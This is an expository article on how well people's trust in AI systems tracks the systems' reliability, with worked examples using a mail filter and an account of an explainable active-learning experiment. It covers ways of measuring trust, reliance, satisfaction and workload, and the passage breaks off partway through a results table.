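# Calibrating human trust in AI systems from training to update: explanations, satisfaction and workload

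## What it means for trust to match reliability

Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how reliable it is. Researchers first studied it in workplaces, where operators of autopilots, plant controllers and similar machines had to decide when to leave a task to the machine and when to take over. People who use artificial intelligence (AI) face the same decision when a program suggests a diagnosis, drafts a contract or sorts email. AI models also change as developers retrain or replace them and users correct them. After each change, the trust people built on the old behaviour may no longer match the model's reliability.

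### Trust, reliance and reliability

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work still starts from, defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable if the agent fails. Reliance is what she does, such as accepting or rejecting a recommendation, or leaving the autopilot on. Reliability is how often the system is right on a stated set of cases. The set has to be stated because reliability can differ a lot between sets. A spam filter might be right about 98 of 100 English emails but only 70 of 100 Portuguese ones.

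Trust in a system, reliance on it and its reliability are separate things. Suppose a traveller distrusts her navigation app because it sent her down a closed road last week. Today her train leaves in twelve minutes and she has no time to study a map, so she relies on the app for every turn. The app may well be highly reliable despite last week's error.

People can also use AI chatbots without trusting them. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science about where they go for help. One called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway, because at two in the morning there was nobody else to ask. The students trusted their teaching assistants more but often avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but large surveys do find heavy use alongside low trust. According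 to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84% of the software developers who answered a 2025 questionnaire used AI tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) reports from Census Bureau data that among American adults who reported AI use in their household in June 2025, only 13.8% trusted the information they got from it. People can use a tool without accepting its output, so neither survey shows how many acted on answers they distrusted.

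Lee and See explained such gaps with a sequence taken from social psychology, in which beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and the intention leads to actual use only if circumstances allow. Time, workload and the operator's confidence in her own skill all affect this process. An operator may therefore trust a controller and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, which is the reverse of the traveller's case. Trust and reliance can also respond to different factors. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people seeking health information from language models, cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task affect how far people rely on AI systems but not how much they trust them.

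### Too much trust and too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described two ways the use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the machine properly. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and false alarms often cause it. Lee and See give examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

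Lee and See traced misuse and disuse partly to poor calibration. Over-trust, which is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, can lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of them can lead to disuse. They called the shortfall distrust, but under-trust is the safer word because some psychologists now treat distrust as a separate attitude. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) explain in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that, on this view, a person can trust a partner highly and still watch closely for harm.

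Lee and See describe two other properties of trust that matter when a model changes. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If a model's accuracy rises from 60% to 95% and a user's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A user with high specificity might trust a translation program with a menu but not with a lease, and would notice the week it got worse. Early experience can interfere with both. Lee and See cite a study in which people whose automation started out unreliable trusted and used it less even after it had improved. The same could happen with a model that begins badly and improves through training.

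Lee and See's advice is to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Developers have an interest in raising trust and can easily come to treat higher trust as success, but when a system is wrong, extra trust makes users more likely to go along with the error. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* warns that simply lowering trust may lead people to avoid the system altogether, without making them any better at deciding when to rely on it.

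The overall level of trust is only part of the problem. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100. A user who accepts every recommendation makes 20 mistakes. A second user knows the 80% figure, so she accepts 80 recommendations and rejects 20, chosen at random. On average she accepts 16 wrong recommendations and rejects 16 right ones, which makes 32 mistakes. Her trust matches the system's reliability exactly, but she makes more mistakes than the user who accepts everything. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. To avoid both, a user must be able to tell right advice from wrong. Calibration therefore has to hold both across versions of a model and across single cases, and success at one level does not guarantee success at the other.

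Trust can also match a system's reliability for the wrong reasons. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), automation researchers consider trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Lee and See cite a survey of more than 1,400 people in which the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as fast responses and photographs of the organisation. Trust based on photographs might match reliability today, but if the service got worse, the photographs would give people no reason to trust it less.

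### How a person trains a model

Much of the evidence on models that change comes from people who were training one at the time. In human-in-the-loop machine learning, people train or correct a model through repeated input. The usual input is a label, such as "spam" or "genuine" for an email. Labeling can be slow. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, cites an estimate that marking up recorded speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording, and marking up its individual sounds 400 times as long.

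Active learning is a way to get by with fewer labels. The program picks the cases that a person should label next, and the work goes round in a loop:

1. A person labels a few cases, and the program fits a first model to them.
2. The program applies the model to all the unlabelled cases and finds the one whose label is most uncertain.
3. The person labels that case.
4. The program retrains the model on all the labels so far.
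5. The loop returns to step 2, and ends when accuracy on a separate set of test cases levels off.

In practice the money or the person's patience may run out first.

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, named the rule in step 2 uncertainty sampling. Suppose there are two possible labels and the model estimates P(spam | x), the probability that email x is spam. The rule selects the email for which |P(spam | x) − 0.5| is smallest. An email at 0.99 would probably teach the model little, because its label is hardly in doubt. An email at 0.52 is almost on the boundary between the two classes, so its label helps to fix where that boundary should be. With more than two labels, uncertainty can be measured in other ways, such as by the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable labels.

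Lewis and Gale tried uncertainty sampling on newswire headlines. They started each run with three headlines from the category they wanted the model to recognise, then added four at a time for 249 rounds, for a total of 999 labels from a pool of 319,463 headlines. The method reduced the number of labels needed for a given level of performance by a factor of as much as 500. That is a best case, largely because the categories were so rare. If one text in a thousand belongs to a category, a random sample of 500 will usually contain none. Settles gives a more ordinary example, in which a model had to separate baseball messages from hockey messages in a collection split evenly between the two. After 30 labels, accuracy was 81% with uncertainty sampling and 73% with random choice.

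The active learning loop shows the person the cases that the model handles least confidently, so anyone who judged the model by those cases alone would probably think it worse than it is. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, note that correct labels become harder to give as the model matures, since the remaining cases are the doubtful ones. They also point out that in the usual set-up the person cannot see how far the model has progressed, so it is hard to decide confidently when to stop labelling. For this reason, experiments often compare an early-stage model, trained on very few labels, with a late-stage model of the same kind, trained on so many that further labels barely improve it. Calibrated trust should be clearly higher for the late-stage model.

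### From training to update

Trust can go wrong as early as training, and at later points too. The research covers five stages of a model's life, and a mail filter can illustrate them all.

1. Training: a person labels emails and the model changes as the labels come in.
2. User correction: people who did not build the filter point out its mistakes, and sometimes the faulty reasons behind them.
3. Launch: new users meet a working filter, and its developers decide what to tell them about its accuracy and weak spots.
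4. Repeated use: the filter stays the same while its users gain experience. Some of them get outcome feedback, meaning that they learn the correct answer after they have made a decision.
5. Update: a new version replaces the old one. It may be better on the whole and still fail on emails that the old version sorted correctly.

Matching trust to reliability requires different things of a person at each stage. During training and correction, the system's reliability changes partly through her own work, so she has at least some reason to expect the change. During repeated use, reliability stays the same, and she has to find out what it is. An update can change it suddenly, without any action on her part and possibly without her noticing.

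### What users see and what they report

Explanations are the remedy researchers have tried most often. A local explanation describes why the model gave one particular output. For an email in the spam folder, it might rank the features that counted most, such as the word "prize", an unknown sender and a link. A global explanation describes the model's overall logic. Another kind shows how the output would change if the input were different, for instance if the email came from a known address.

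The case for explanations fits Lee and See's account of trust, in which people can judge automation by its performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Past results inform people about performance. An explanation informs them about process, which in principle should help them decide whether to trust an output. A reader has some reason to accept the verdict if the deciding word was "prize", and a reason to reject it if the word was "Tuesday". Visser and colleagues observe that writing on explainable AI has stressed helping people trust correct outputs and neglected helping them reject wrong ones.

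A confidence score is a number attached to an output, giving the model's estimate of the chance that the output is right. A score of 90% is helpful if about nine in ten outputs with that score are right, and misleading if only six in ten are. Lewis and Gale faced this problem early on. The standard formula for estimating such probabilities from the words in a text treats the words as independent of one another, which they never are, so the estimates were systematically inaccurate. They fitted a correction to the data and described that general technique as a partial solution. Developers therefore need to check confidence scores before displaying them, or they will pass the model's calibration errors on to its users.

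Experiments on these displays usually measure more than trust. Satisfaction is how content a person says she is with the task or the system. Perceived workload is how much effort she says the task took, often measured with items from the NASA Task Load Index questionnaire. Neither necessarily reflects how well she did. Many studies also measure need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. It matters because explanations take effort to read and think through, which some people welcome and others find a nuisance. Ghai and colleagues found that need for cognition was among the traits that affected how people received a model's explanations.

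The first question is whether explanations make trust follow reliability as a model changes. Showing that explanations raise trust would not answer this, because trust might rise as much for a bad model as for a good one. Visser and colleagues' 2023 survey of the field found mixed or inconclusive evidence even for the simpler link between explanation and trust. The second question is whether trust, satisfaction and workload move together. If they do, a developer could track one and infer the others. Otherwise, users may be pleased with a change that leaves their trust badly matched to the model, or ask to remove a change that corrects their trust because they find it tiring.

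## Measuring whether trust follows reliability

To test whether trust follows reliability across versions of a system, a researcher needs at least two versions, a reliability figure for each, and a measure of trust that applies to both. She then checks whether trust changed as much as reliability did. To test calibration across individual cases, she must also check whether people accepted right answers more readily than wrong ones.

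### Fixing the benchmark

The benchmark is the reliability figure that trust should match. It could be the system's accuracy on a large test set or its accuracy on the cases a participant saw. With few cases per person, the two figures can differ widely, so someone whose trust perfectly matches the system's accuracy on her 15 cases may look badly calibrated against the test-set figure. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) compared people's trust in a skin-lesion classifier with both figures. Case-by-case trust was closest to the accuracy people had experienced, though Ventura and colleagues thought the match might be due to chance.

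The benchmark also depends on how researchers select cases. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) picked 350 of 14,042 multiple-choice questions to cover the range of a language model's confidence, from near-guesses to near-certainty. GPT-3.5, one of their models, correctly answered 55% of the questions selected for it. Participants' trust should therefore have matched 55%, whatever the model scored on the full set.

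Users' own judgments cannot serve as the benchmark for whether their trust matches a system's reliability. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* had no data on system performance, so it asked users whether their trust matched what the system could do. It calls the result "self-assessed" calibration and notes that a direct assessment needs independent evidence of performance. A user who over-trusts a system will probably say that her trust is about right, because otherwise she would have lowered it.

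The two versions should also differ enough for people to notice. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, a review of research on automation at work, reports that users are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability than to small ones. If trust does not change between a version that is 78% reliable and one that is 80% reliable, the researcher learns very little. The invented example below uses two versions of a mail filter, one right on about 64% of emails and the other on about 80%.

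### Choosing a measure of trust

Trust is an attitude, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask people. The questionnaire that AI researchers use most often dates from 2000 and has twelve statements, such as "I am confident in the AI", which people rate from 1 to 7. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested it on 1,485 people. Each person watched one video of an AI working well and one of a different AI failing, such as a chatbot that said the sky was brown. Trust scores were clearly higher for the systems that worked well. A model that treated the seven positive statements as measuring trust and the five negative ones as measuring distrust fitted the answers better than a single scale, though it still missed one of the usual thresholds for good fit. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend separate scores for trust and distrust. They also warn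 against single questions and home-made questionnaires, which few researchers validate and which make studies hard to compare.

Even a validated questionnaire does not measure trust in the same units as accuracy, so nobody can say whether a score of 5.2 out of 7 is too much trust in a filter that is right 80% of the time. A researcher can see that the score rose, but not whether it rose enough. A questionnaire that can distinguish a truthful chatbot from an absurd one also may not be sensitive enough to register an improvement in accuracy from 64% to 80%.

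There is some evidence that trust ratings do not reflect changes in reliability far larger than that. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), people used an automated aid to identify colours. During the task, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust did not differ between the groups at any point, although people's dependence on the aid followed its reliability.

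Trust ratings can still predict behaviour. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked doctors to rate their trust in a simulated diagnostic assistant from 0 to 10 after each of 30 cases, once they had learned the correct diagnosis. When their trust was high, the doctors went on to accept 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. A trust rating may therefore be a good predictor of what a person will do next but a much weaker measure of whether the system has improved.

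A second method is to ask people how many out of 100 emails like these the filter will sort correctly. The answer is in the same unit as the benchmark, so the researcher can subtract one from the other. She can also pay participants for accurate estimates, as Ventura and colleagues did, without rewarding either high or low trust. The objection is that beliefs about performance are only one part of trust. Someone may think a filter is right 95% of the time and still not trust it with replies to her job applications. In practice, people may not separate trust from perceived accuracy, since ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy nearly coincided in the skin-lesion study.

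The third method measures behaviour through the agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which the user's final decision matches the system's output. It takes little effort to collect, because developers can often compute it from logs, and it does not depend on how a question is worded. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* observes that researchers have used it to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, although these are different concepts. However, the rate counts agreement with a wrong answer the same as agreement with a right one. People also agree for reasons unrelated to trust, such as lack of time.

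The fourth method splits the agreement rate into how often users follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. This measures under-reliance and over-reliance directly. The researcher must know the correct answer in every case and needs many more cases, because a good system makes few mistakes to study.

Estimated accuracy is best for comparing versions, and the two separate rates are best for comparing cases. A validated questionnaire is worth adding when the attitude itself matters, for instance when predicting whether people will keep using the system.

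### Comparing versions

Two quantities describe how well trust follows a change of version. The calibration gap is perceived accuracy minus actual accuracy, for one version at a time. A positive gap means over-trust and a negative one under-trust. The slope is the change in perceived accuracy divided by the change in actual accuracy:

slope = (estimate for version 2 − estimate for version 1) / (accuracy of version 2 − accuracy of version 1)

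A slope of 1 means that perceived accuracy moved exactly as far as actual accuracy, and a slope of 0 means that users did not react at all. (Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" in a different sense, for the difference between people's confidence in a language model's answers and the model's own confidence.)

Suppose a developer tries three ways of displaying the mail filter's verdicts, and users of each display estimate the accuracy of both versions.

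| Display | Estimate for the 64% version | Estimate for the 80% version | Calibration gaps | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 77 | +11 and −3 | 0.125 |
| B | 62 | 72 | −2 and −8 | 0.625 |
| C | 55 | 71 | −9 and −9 | 1 |

The best display depends on the developer's goal. If she tested only the 80% version, she would choose A, where users' estimate is just 3 points off. But users of A barely noticed a 16-point improvement, so they would probably be just as slow to notice if an update made the filter worse. Display B has the smallest gaps on average. Display C has the largest, but its users registered the whole improvement and were 9 points too pessimistic each time. One statement about the filter's true accuracy might correct that error for every version, whereas no single correction would work for A, because its users are too optimistic about one version and too pessimistic about the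 other.

Some designs use a threshold to decide whether the gap between trust and reliability counts as miscalibration. *CRiDiT* (2026), a test system that monitors trust while people use an AI, subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust. If the difference exceeds the threshold in either direction, the system displays a warning and prompts the language model to adjust. With a threshold of 10 points, users of display C would count as well calibrated for both versions, but with a threshold of 5 they would count as under-trusting both. *CRiDiT* sensibly recommends a lower threshold where the risks are higher. Because the threshold can vary, reports that describe users as "calibrated" need to state which one they used.

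The slope is also unstable when the versions are close in accuracy, because the divisor is small and a slight change in the estimates can change the slope greatly. An average slope can also hide differences between people. A slope of 0.5 might mean that every user registered half of the improvement, or that half the users registered all of it and the rest none. The second pattern is quite possible, because *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) cites earlier work suggesting that the same change in a machine's capabilities alters some people's trust substantially and other people's only a little.

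### Comparing single cases

Case-level discrimination is how well a user separates the system's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a user of the 80% version handles 100 emails, and each verdict is either "spam" or "genuine". She follows 72 of the 80 right verdicts and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Her agreement rate of 86% is reasonably close to the system's 80% accuracy, but she followed 90% of the right verdicts and 70% of the wrong ones, so she was not much more cautious when the system was wrong. She made 78 correct decisions, two fewer than if she had accepted every verdict.

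Other users could also agree 86% of the time with very different results. A user who followed all 80 right verdicts and 6 of the wrong ones would make 94 correct decisions, while one who followed all 20 wrong verdicts and 66 of the right ones would make only 66.

Combining the counts into a single score can create a similar problem. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust*, sort decisions into the same four groups (right or wrong outputs, trusted or not) and summarise them with an F1 score, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. They calculate that a user who trusts every output scores about 0.67 with a model that is right half the time, and 0.97 with one that is right in 757 cases out of 809. The score would therefore rise after an update that made the model more accurate, even if people had learned nothing, so the two rates should stay separate.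 Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that this sort of user is hidden when the model is highly accurate, but can be identified from the four counts.

The two rates are also flawed, because people sometimes agree with a system for reasons unrelated to its advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when the user's first answer already matched the AI's. Researchers usually address this by asking for the user's own answer before showing the advice. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

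Suppose the user of the mail filter had judged each email herself before seeing the filter's verdict. Of the 80 emails the filter got right, she had already agreed with it on 60, and she switched to its verdict on 12 of the other 20. Of the 20 it got wrong, she had made the same mistake on 10, and she gave up her correct answer on 4 of the other 10. She still accepted 72 correct verdicts and 14 wrong ones, as before, but the filter misled her on only 4 of the 14, because she had already made the other 10 mistakes herself.

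Relative AI reliance is the share of the user's own mistakes that she corrects when the advice is right, here 12 out of 20. Relative self-reliance is the share of her own right answers that she keeps when the advice is wrong, here 6 out of 10. About half of the studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used these two measures, which date only from 2023.

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people tell a signal from noise, turns the same data into an ability and a tendency. Let H be the rate at which users follow right advice and F the rate at which they follow wrong advice. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

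- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Sensitivity is 0 when users follow right and wrong advice equally often. Bias is positive when they tend to reject advice and negative when they tend to accept it. When the user of the mail filter disagreed with it, H was 60% and F was 40%, so her d′ was about 0.5 and her c was 0.

Real users are about as bad at telling right advice from wrong, but they keep their own answers more often. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on topics ranging from skin cancer to deepfake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those pooled rates correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6.

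The split matters because a display may change the bias without changing overall performance, so comparing accuracy alone can miss the effect. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people reached similar accuracy with different decision-support designs, but a design that gave them a recommendation led them to decide on less evidence.

If participants rate each answer on a scale, a researcher can use their ratings instead of their yes-or-no decisions. Steyvers and colleagues had people estimate the probability that each answer was right. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUC well above 0.5 may still be of limited use. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a language model with a well-calibrated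 confidence score and an AUC of 0.71, which the paper describes as typical of the literature. To cut the error rate from 25% to 5% by discarding doubtful answers, a developer would have to discard 52% of the right ones. A user who relied on that confidence score alone would face the same trade-off.

### Testing whether an explanation changes the slope

The central question about explanations is whether they steepen the slope. Researchers usually test it with a regression, a formula that predicts each person's estimate from the version and the display she saw:

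estimate = b₀ + b₁ × version + b₂ × explanation + b₃ × (version × explanation) + person + error

Here "version" is 0 for the weaker version and 1 for the better one, and "explanation" is 0 without an explanation and 1 with it. Suppose display A gives no explanation and display C gives one. Then b₀ is 75, the estimate for the weaker version without an explanation. Without an explanation, improving the filter raises the estimate by 2 points, so b₁ is 2. The explanation lowers the estimate for the weaker version from 75 to 55, so b₂ is −20. With the explanation, improving the filter raises the estimate by 16 points instead of 2, so b₃ is the difference, 14.

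The last number, b₃, is the interaction between stage and explanation, which shows whether the explanation changed how strongly trust follows reliability. Dividing it by the 16-point difference in accuracy gives 0.875, the difference between the slopes of C and A. A researcher who looked only at averages would report that the explanation reduced perceived accuracy by 13 points, and might well conclude that it damaged trust. Ghai and colleagues looked for this kind of interaction in their 2020 active learning experiment, which compared an early-stage model with a late-stage one.

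A positive interaction does not guarantee good calibration. If estimates had risen from 40 to 80 with the explanation, b₃ would be 38 and the slope 2.5, a large overreaction. The researcher should therefore also compare b₁ + b₃, the total rise in estimates with the explanation, to the true rise of 16.

The "person" term makes this a mixed-effects regression. Some people give high estimates for everything and others give low ones, so two answers from the same person are not independent evidence. The term allows each participant a different starting level. A similar term can allow for cases that are unusually easy or hard. If participants make several estimates for each version, a further term can let the effect of the version vary from person to person. Without this last term, the analysis may overstate how certain a result is.

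### How many cases and how many people

People can only follow reliability as closely as their evidence allows. Imagine a participant who sees 20 emails sorted by each version, learns the correct answer every time and keeps a perfect count. The standard error of the difference between her two counts, expressed as proportions, is

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 20 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 20) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points, almost as large as the true difference of 16. In about one run in six, the better version will do no better than the weaker one on the emails she happens to see. If she then reports that the filter has not improved, she has made no mistake. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, she would need about this many emails from each version:

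(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.64 × 0.36 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.16² ≈ 120

Few experiments show participants as many as 240 cases, so a low slope in a short study may reflect too little evidence rather than poor judgement. In principle, an explanation could help by giving participants a reason to doubt the filter after a single case, for example by showing that it relied on the word "Tuesday".

Recruiting more people helps only if they see different cases. If everybody sees the same 20 emails, any quirk in that selection affects all the results, and adding participants will not average it out. Ventura and colleagues gave each participant one of five packages of 15 skin lesions. On average, the package accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far people's case-by-case trust lay from the benchmarks, while the information they received in advance accounted for about 3%. Part of that gap follows arithmetically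 from differences in the classifier's accuracy between packages. In the trust ratings themselves, the package accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the advance information for 5.4%.

The number of people depends on how much individual changes in estimates vary. Suppose each participant judges both versions and the researcher wants to distinguish display A, where estimates rise by 2 points, from display B, where they rise by 10. If sampling luck contributes a standard deviation of 14 points, and all other differences between people contribute another 14, the total is √(14² + 14²), or about 20. The number of people per display is then

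2 × 20² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 8² ≈ 100

She can halve the number of people she needs by fixing how many answers are right in each set of emails, rather than leaving it to chance. With 25 emails per version, she can arrange for exactly 16 to be right in one set and 20 in the other, which gives 64% and 80%. The standard deviation then falls to 14 points, and she needs about 50 people per display. If each person saw only one version, and single estimates varied by 20 points, she would need nearly 200 people in each of four groups.

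A workable study of displays A and B could therefore go like this:

1. Recruit about 100 people and assign half of them to each display.
2. For each person, draw 25 emails per version from a large pool, with 16 right verdicts for the weaker version and 20 for the better one. Half the participants start with the weaker version, since early experience can colour later trust.
3. For each email, ask for the participant's own verdict, show the filter's verdict in the assigned display, and record her final decision.
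4. After each set of 25, ask how many of 100 similar emails that version would sort correctly.
5. Compare the rise in estimates between displays, then compare how often people switched to right and to wrong verdicts.

The researcher should withhold the correct answers until the end. Otherwise participants could count how often the AI was right, and the study would test their counting as well as the display. She should also run a pilot, because the 14-point figure for differences between people is a guess.

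Each participant in this study sees only 14 wrong verdicts, too few to measure one person's discrimination. The participants assigned to each display see about 700 in total, which is enough for a reasonable average, although only those that contradict a participant's first answer can be used to measure reliance. Measurement gets harder as systems improve, because a filter that is right 98% of the time would give only one wrong verdict in 50 emails on average. Researchers can add errors, but they are then testing participants on a less reliable system than the one people will use, and they must adjust the benchmark to match.

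### Separating too much reliance from reliance in the wrong cases

Counts of wrong advice followed and right advice rejected can mislead about whether people rely on an AI too much or too little. The user of the mail filter would have done better by accepting every verdict, even though over-reliance looks like her main problem because she accepted 14 wrong verdicts and rejected 8 right ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found the same contradiction in published research. Teams of a human and an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on it too little, but researchers attribute most of the errors in such studies to people accepting bad advice.

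Guo and colleagues solve this by separating how often a person relies on the AI from how well she chooses when to rely on it. The reliance level is the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. In the example, she switched to the AI's answer in 16 of 30 disagreements, so her level was 53%. They judge whether that is too high or too low by comparing her with an imaginary decision-maker who sees the same information and uses it perfectly.

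Suppose the 30 disagreements were of two recognisable kinds. In 20 the email came from a stranger, and the filter was right in 18 of them. In the other 10 it came from a colleague, and the filter was right in only 2. The calculation needs four scores, each a number of correct decisions out of 100:

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the filter (80) or always keeping one's own answer (70). It is 80.
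- The benchmark is the score of the perfect decision-maker. She follows the filter about strangers and herself about colleagues, and gets 60 + 18 + 8 = 86.
- The constrained benchmark is the best expected score for someone who must switch exactly as often as the real user, 16 times. She follows the filter on 16 of the 20 emails from strangers and gets 60 + 14.4 + 0.4 + 8 = 82.8.
- The user's actual score is 78.

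The perfect decision-maker switches in 20 of the 30 disagreements, or 67%. The user switches in only 53%, so she under-relies, even though the raw counts looked like over-reliance. As a result she loses 86 − 82.8 = 3.2 correct decisions, the reliance loss. She loses another 82.8 − 78 = 4.8 by switching on the wrong emails, the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance between baseline and benchmark, here 6, to compare experiments with different tasks. This gives 0.53 and 0.8. Advice to trust the filter more would address only the smaller loss, so she would gain more from learning that it misjudges emails from colleagues.

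The method changed the interpretation of three published experiments. In one, people used AI advice and explanations to answer questions from a law school admission test. The original researchers suspected that the explanations had failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on it too much, but found that this reduced performance very little and that nearly all the loss came from poor discrimination. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even perfect use of both would barely have beaten the AI alone, so the study could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together, whatever explanations it used.

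In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss than those who saw the AI's answer from the start, but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer therefore slightly changes how people use the AI, as well as providing a measurement. Studies that ask for one may overestimate how well people rely on systems that don't, such as most mail filters.

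The benchmark depends on how finely the researcher divides the cases. If she treated every email as its own kind, the perfect decision-maker would know each outcome in advance and would score 90 instead of 86. Guo and colleagues used this generous version for their main results, because almost every hotel review or exam question is unique, and then checked their conclusions with a cautious version that groups similar cases. The framework also assumes that the final decision is either the human's answer or the AI's. That assumption suits a spam filter but not a sales forecast, where someone who expects 100 and sees the AI predict 140 may settle on 120.

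## Explaining a model while a person trains it

In active learning, the person training a model sees little sign of how much it has improved. Ghai and colleagues tested whether people would recognise a better model if each case came with the model's prediction and the reasons for it. Their 2020 experiment was among the first to show people explanations from a model that was still learning, and it remains the most direct evidence on whether explanations help people match their trust to a model's reliability during training.

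### Three ways to train the same model

Ghai and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to help build a model that predicts from details such as age, education and occupation whether a customer earns more than $80,000 a year. Before starting, participants judged 20 practice cases and learned the right answer to each. They could also consult a document showing how common high incomes were by occupation, age band and other details.

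Each participant then taught two models, answering 20 queries for each. The program retrained the model after every answer. Participants worked with one of three displays:

- Labels only: they saw a customer's profile and judged whether the income was above $80,000.
- Predictions: they also saw the model's prediction and judged whether it was correct.
- Explanations: they saw the prediction and a bar chart of the features behind it, and they rated the chart as well.

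The early-stage model started with two labelled customers, chosen so that its accuracy was between 50% and 55%. The late-stage model started with the same two customers plus 200 more, which the program had selected by active learning and labelled from census records. In simulations, accuracy had levelled off by about that point. Half the participants used the late-stage model first. All participants knew that the two configurations would differ in initial performance and learning ability, but not which was better. After 20 queries, the early-stage model was right on 64% to 67% of a separate set of test cases, depending on the display, and the late-stage model was right on about 80%.

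After each model, participants answered a questionnaire on a scale of 1 to 5. Eight items measured how much they would trust the model in use, five measured satisfaction, and two from the NASA Task Load Index measured workload. Ghai and colleagues excluded one person who failed the attention checks, leaving 36 participants, 12 for each display.

### How the chart is made

The model was a logistic regression, which adds up points for and against a high income and turns the total into a probability:

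score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

P(high income) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Each x is a feature of the customer, and each b is a coefficient that the program learns from the labels. A feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the customer's value for that feature. The intercept, b₀, which the chart called the "base chance", is the score of a customer whose features are all zero. It was negative because most people in the data earned less than $80,000.

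Here is the calculation for an invented customer:

| Feature | Customer's value | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | manager (1) | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Marital status | never married (1) | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Education | 4 years above average | +0.2 per year | +0.8 |
| Working hours | 10 above average | +0.03 per hour | +0.3 |
| Age | 5 years below average | +0.04 per year | −0.2 |
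| All other features | | | +0.1 |
| Base chance | | | −1.5 |
| Score | | | −0.4 |

A score of −0.4 gives a probability of 40%, so the model predicts an income below $80,000. The chart shows the five largest contributions and leaves out the small remainder. Green bars show contributions toward a high income, red bars show contributions against it, and an orange bar shows the base chance.

Three of this customer's five features point to a high income, but the model predicts a low one because the base chance outweighs them. This confused some participants. One complained that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000."

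The chart changes as the model learns. If the participant answers that this customer does earn more than $80,000, retraining might move the coefficient for "never married" from −1.0 to −0.7. The customer's score would then be −0.1 and the probability about 48%. The prediction would stay the same, but the red bar would be visibly shorter. A participant who sees the chart can therefore notice changes that the prediction alone would not show, as well as coefficients that make no sense. With so few labels, an early-stage model's coefficients depend heavily on which customers have been labeled, and one participant asked, "how is divorce a positive thing".

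A logistic regression is simple enough for the chart to show exactly how it reaches a prediction, apart from the omitted features. For a neural network, developers usually have to approximate each feature's contribution, and the approximation may be wrong. The results below therefore come from unusually favourable conditions for an explanation.

### Trust, satisfaction and workload

These are the average ratings on the five-point scales:

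| Model | Display | Trust | Satisfaction | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | Labels only | 3.14 | 4.23 | 2.08 |
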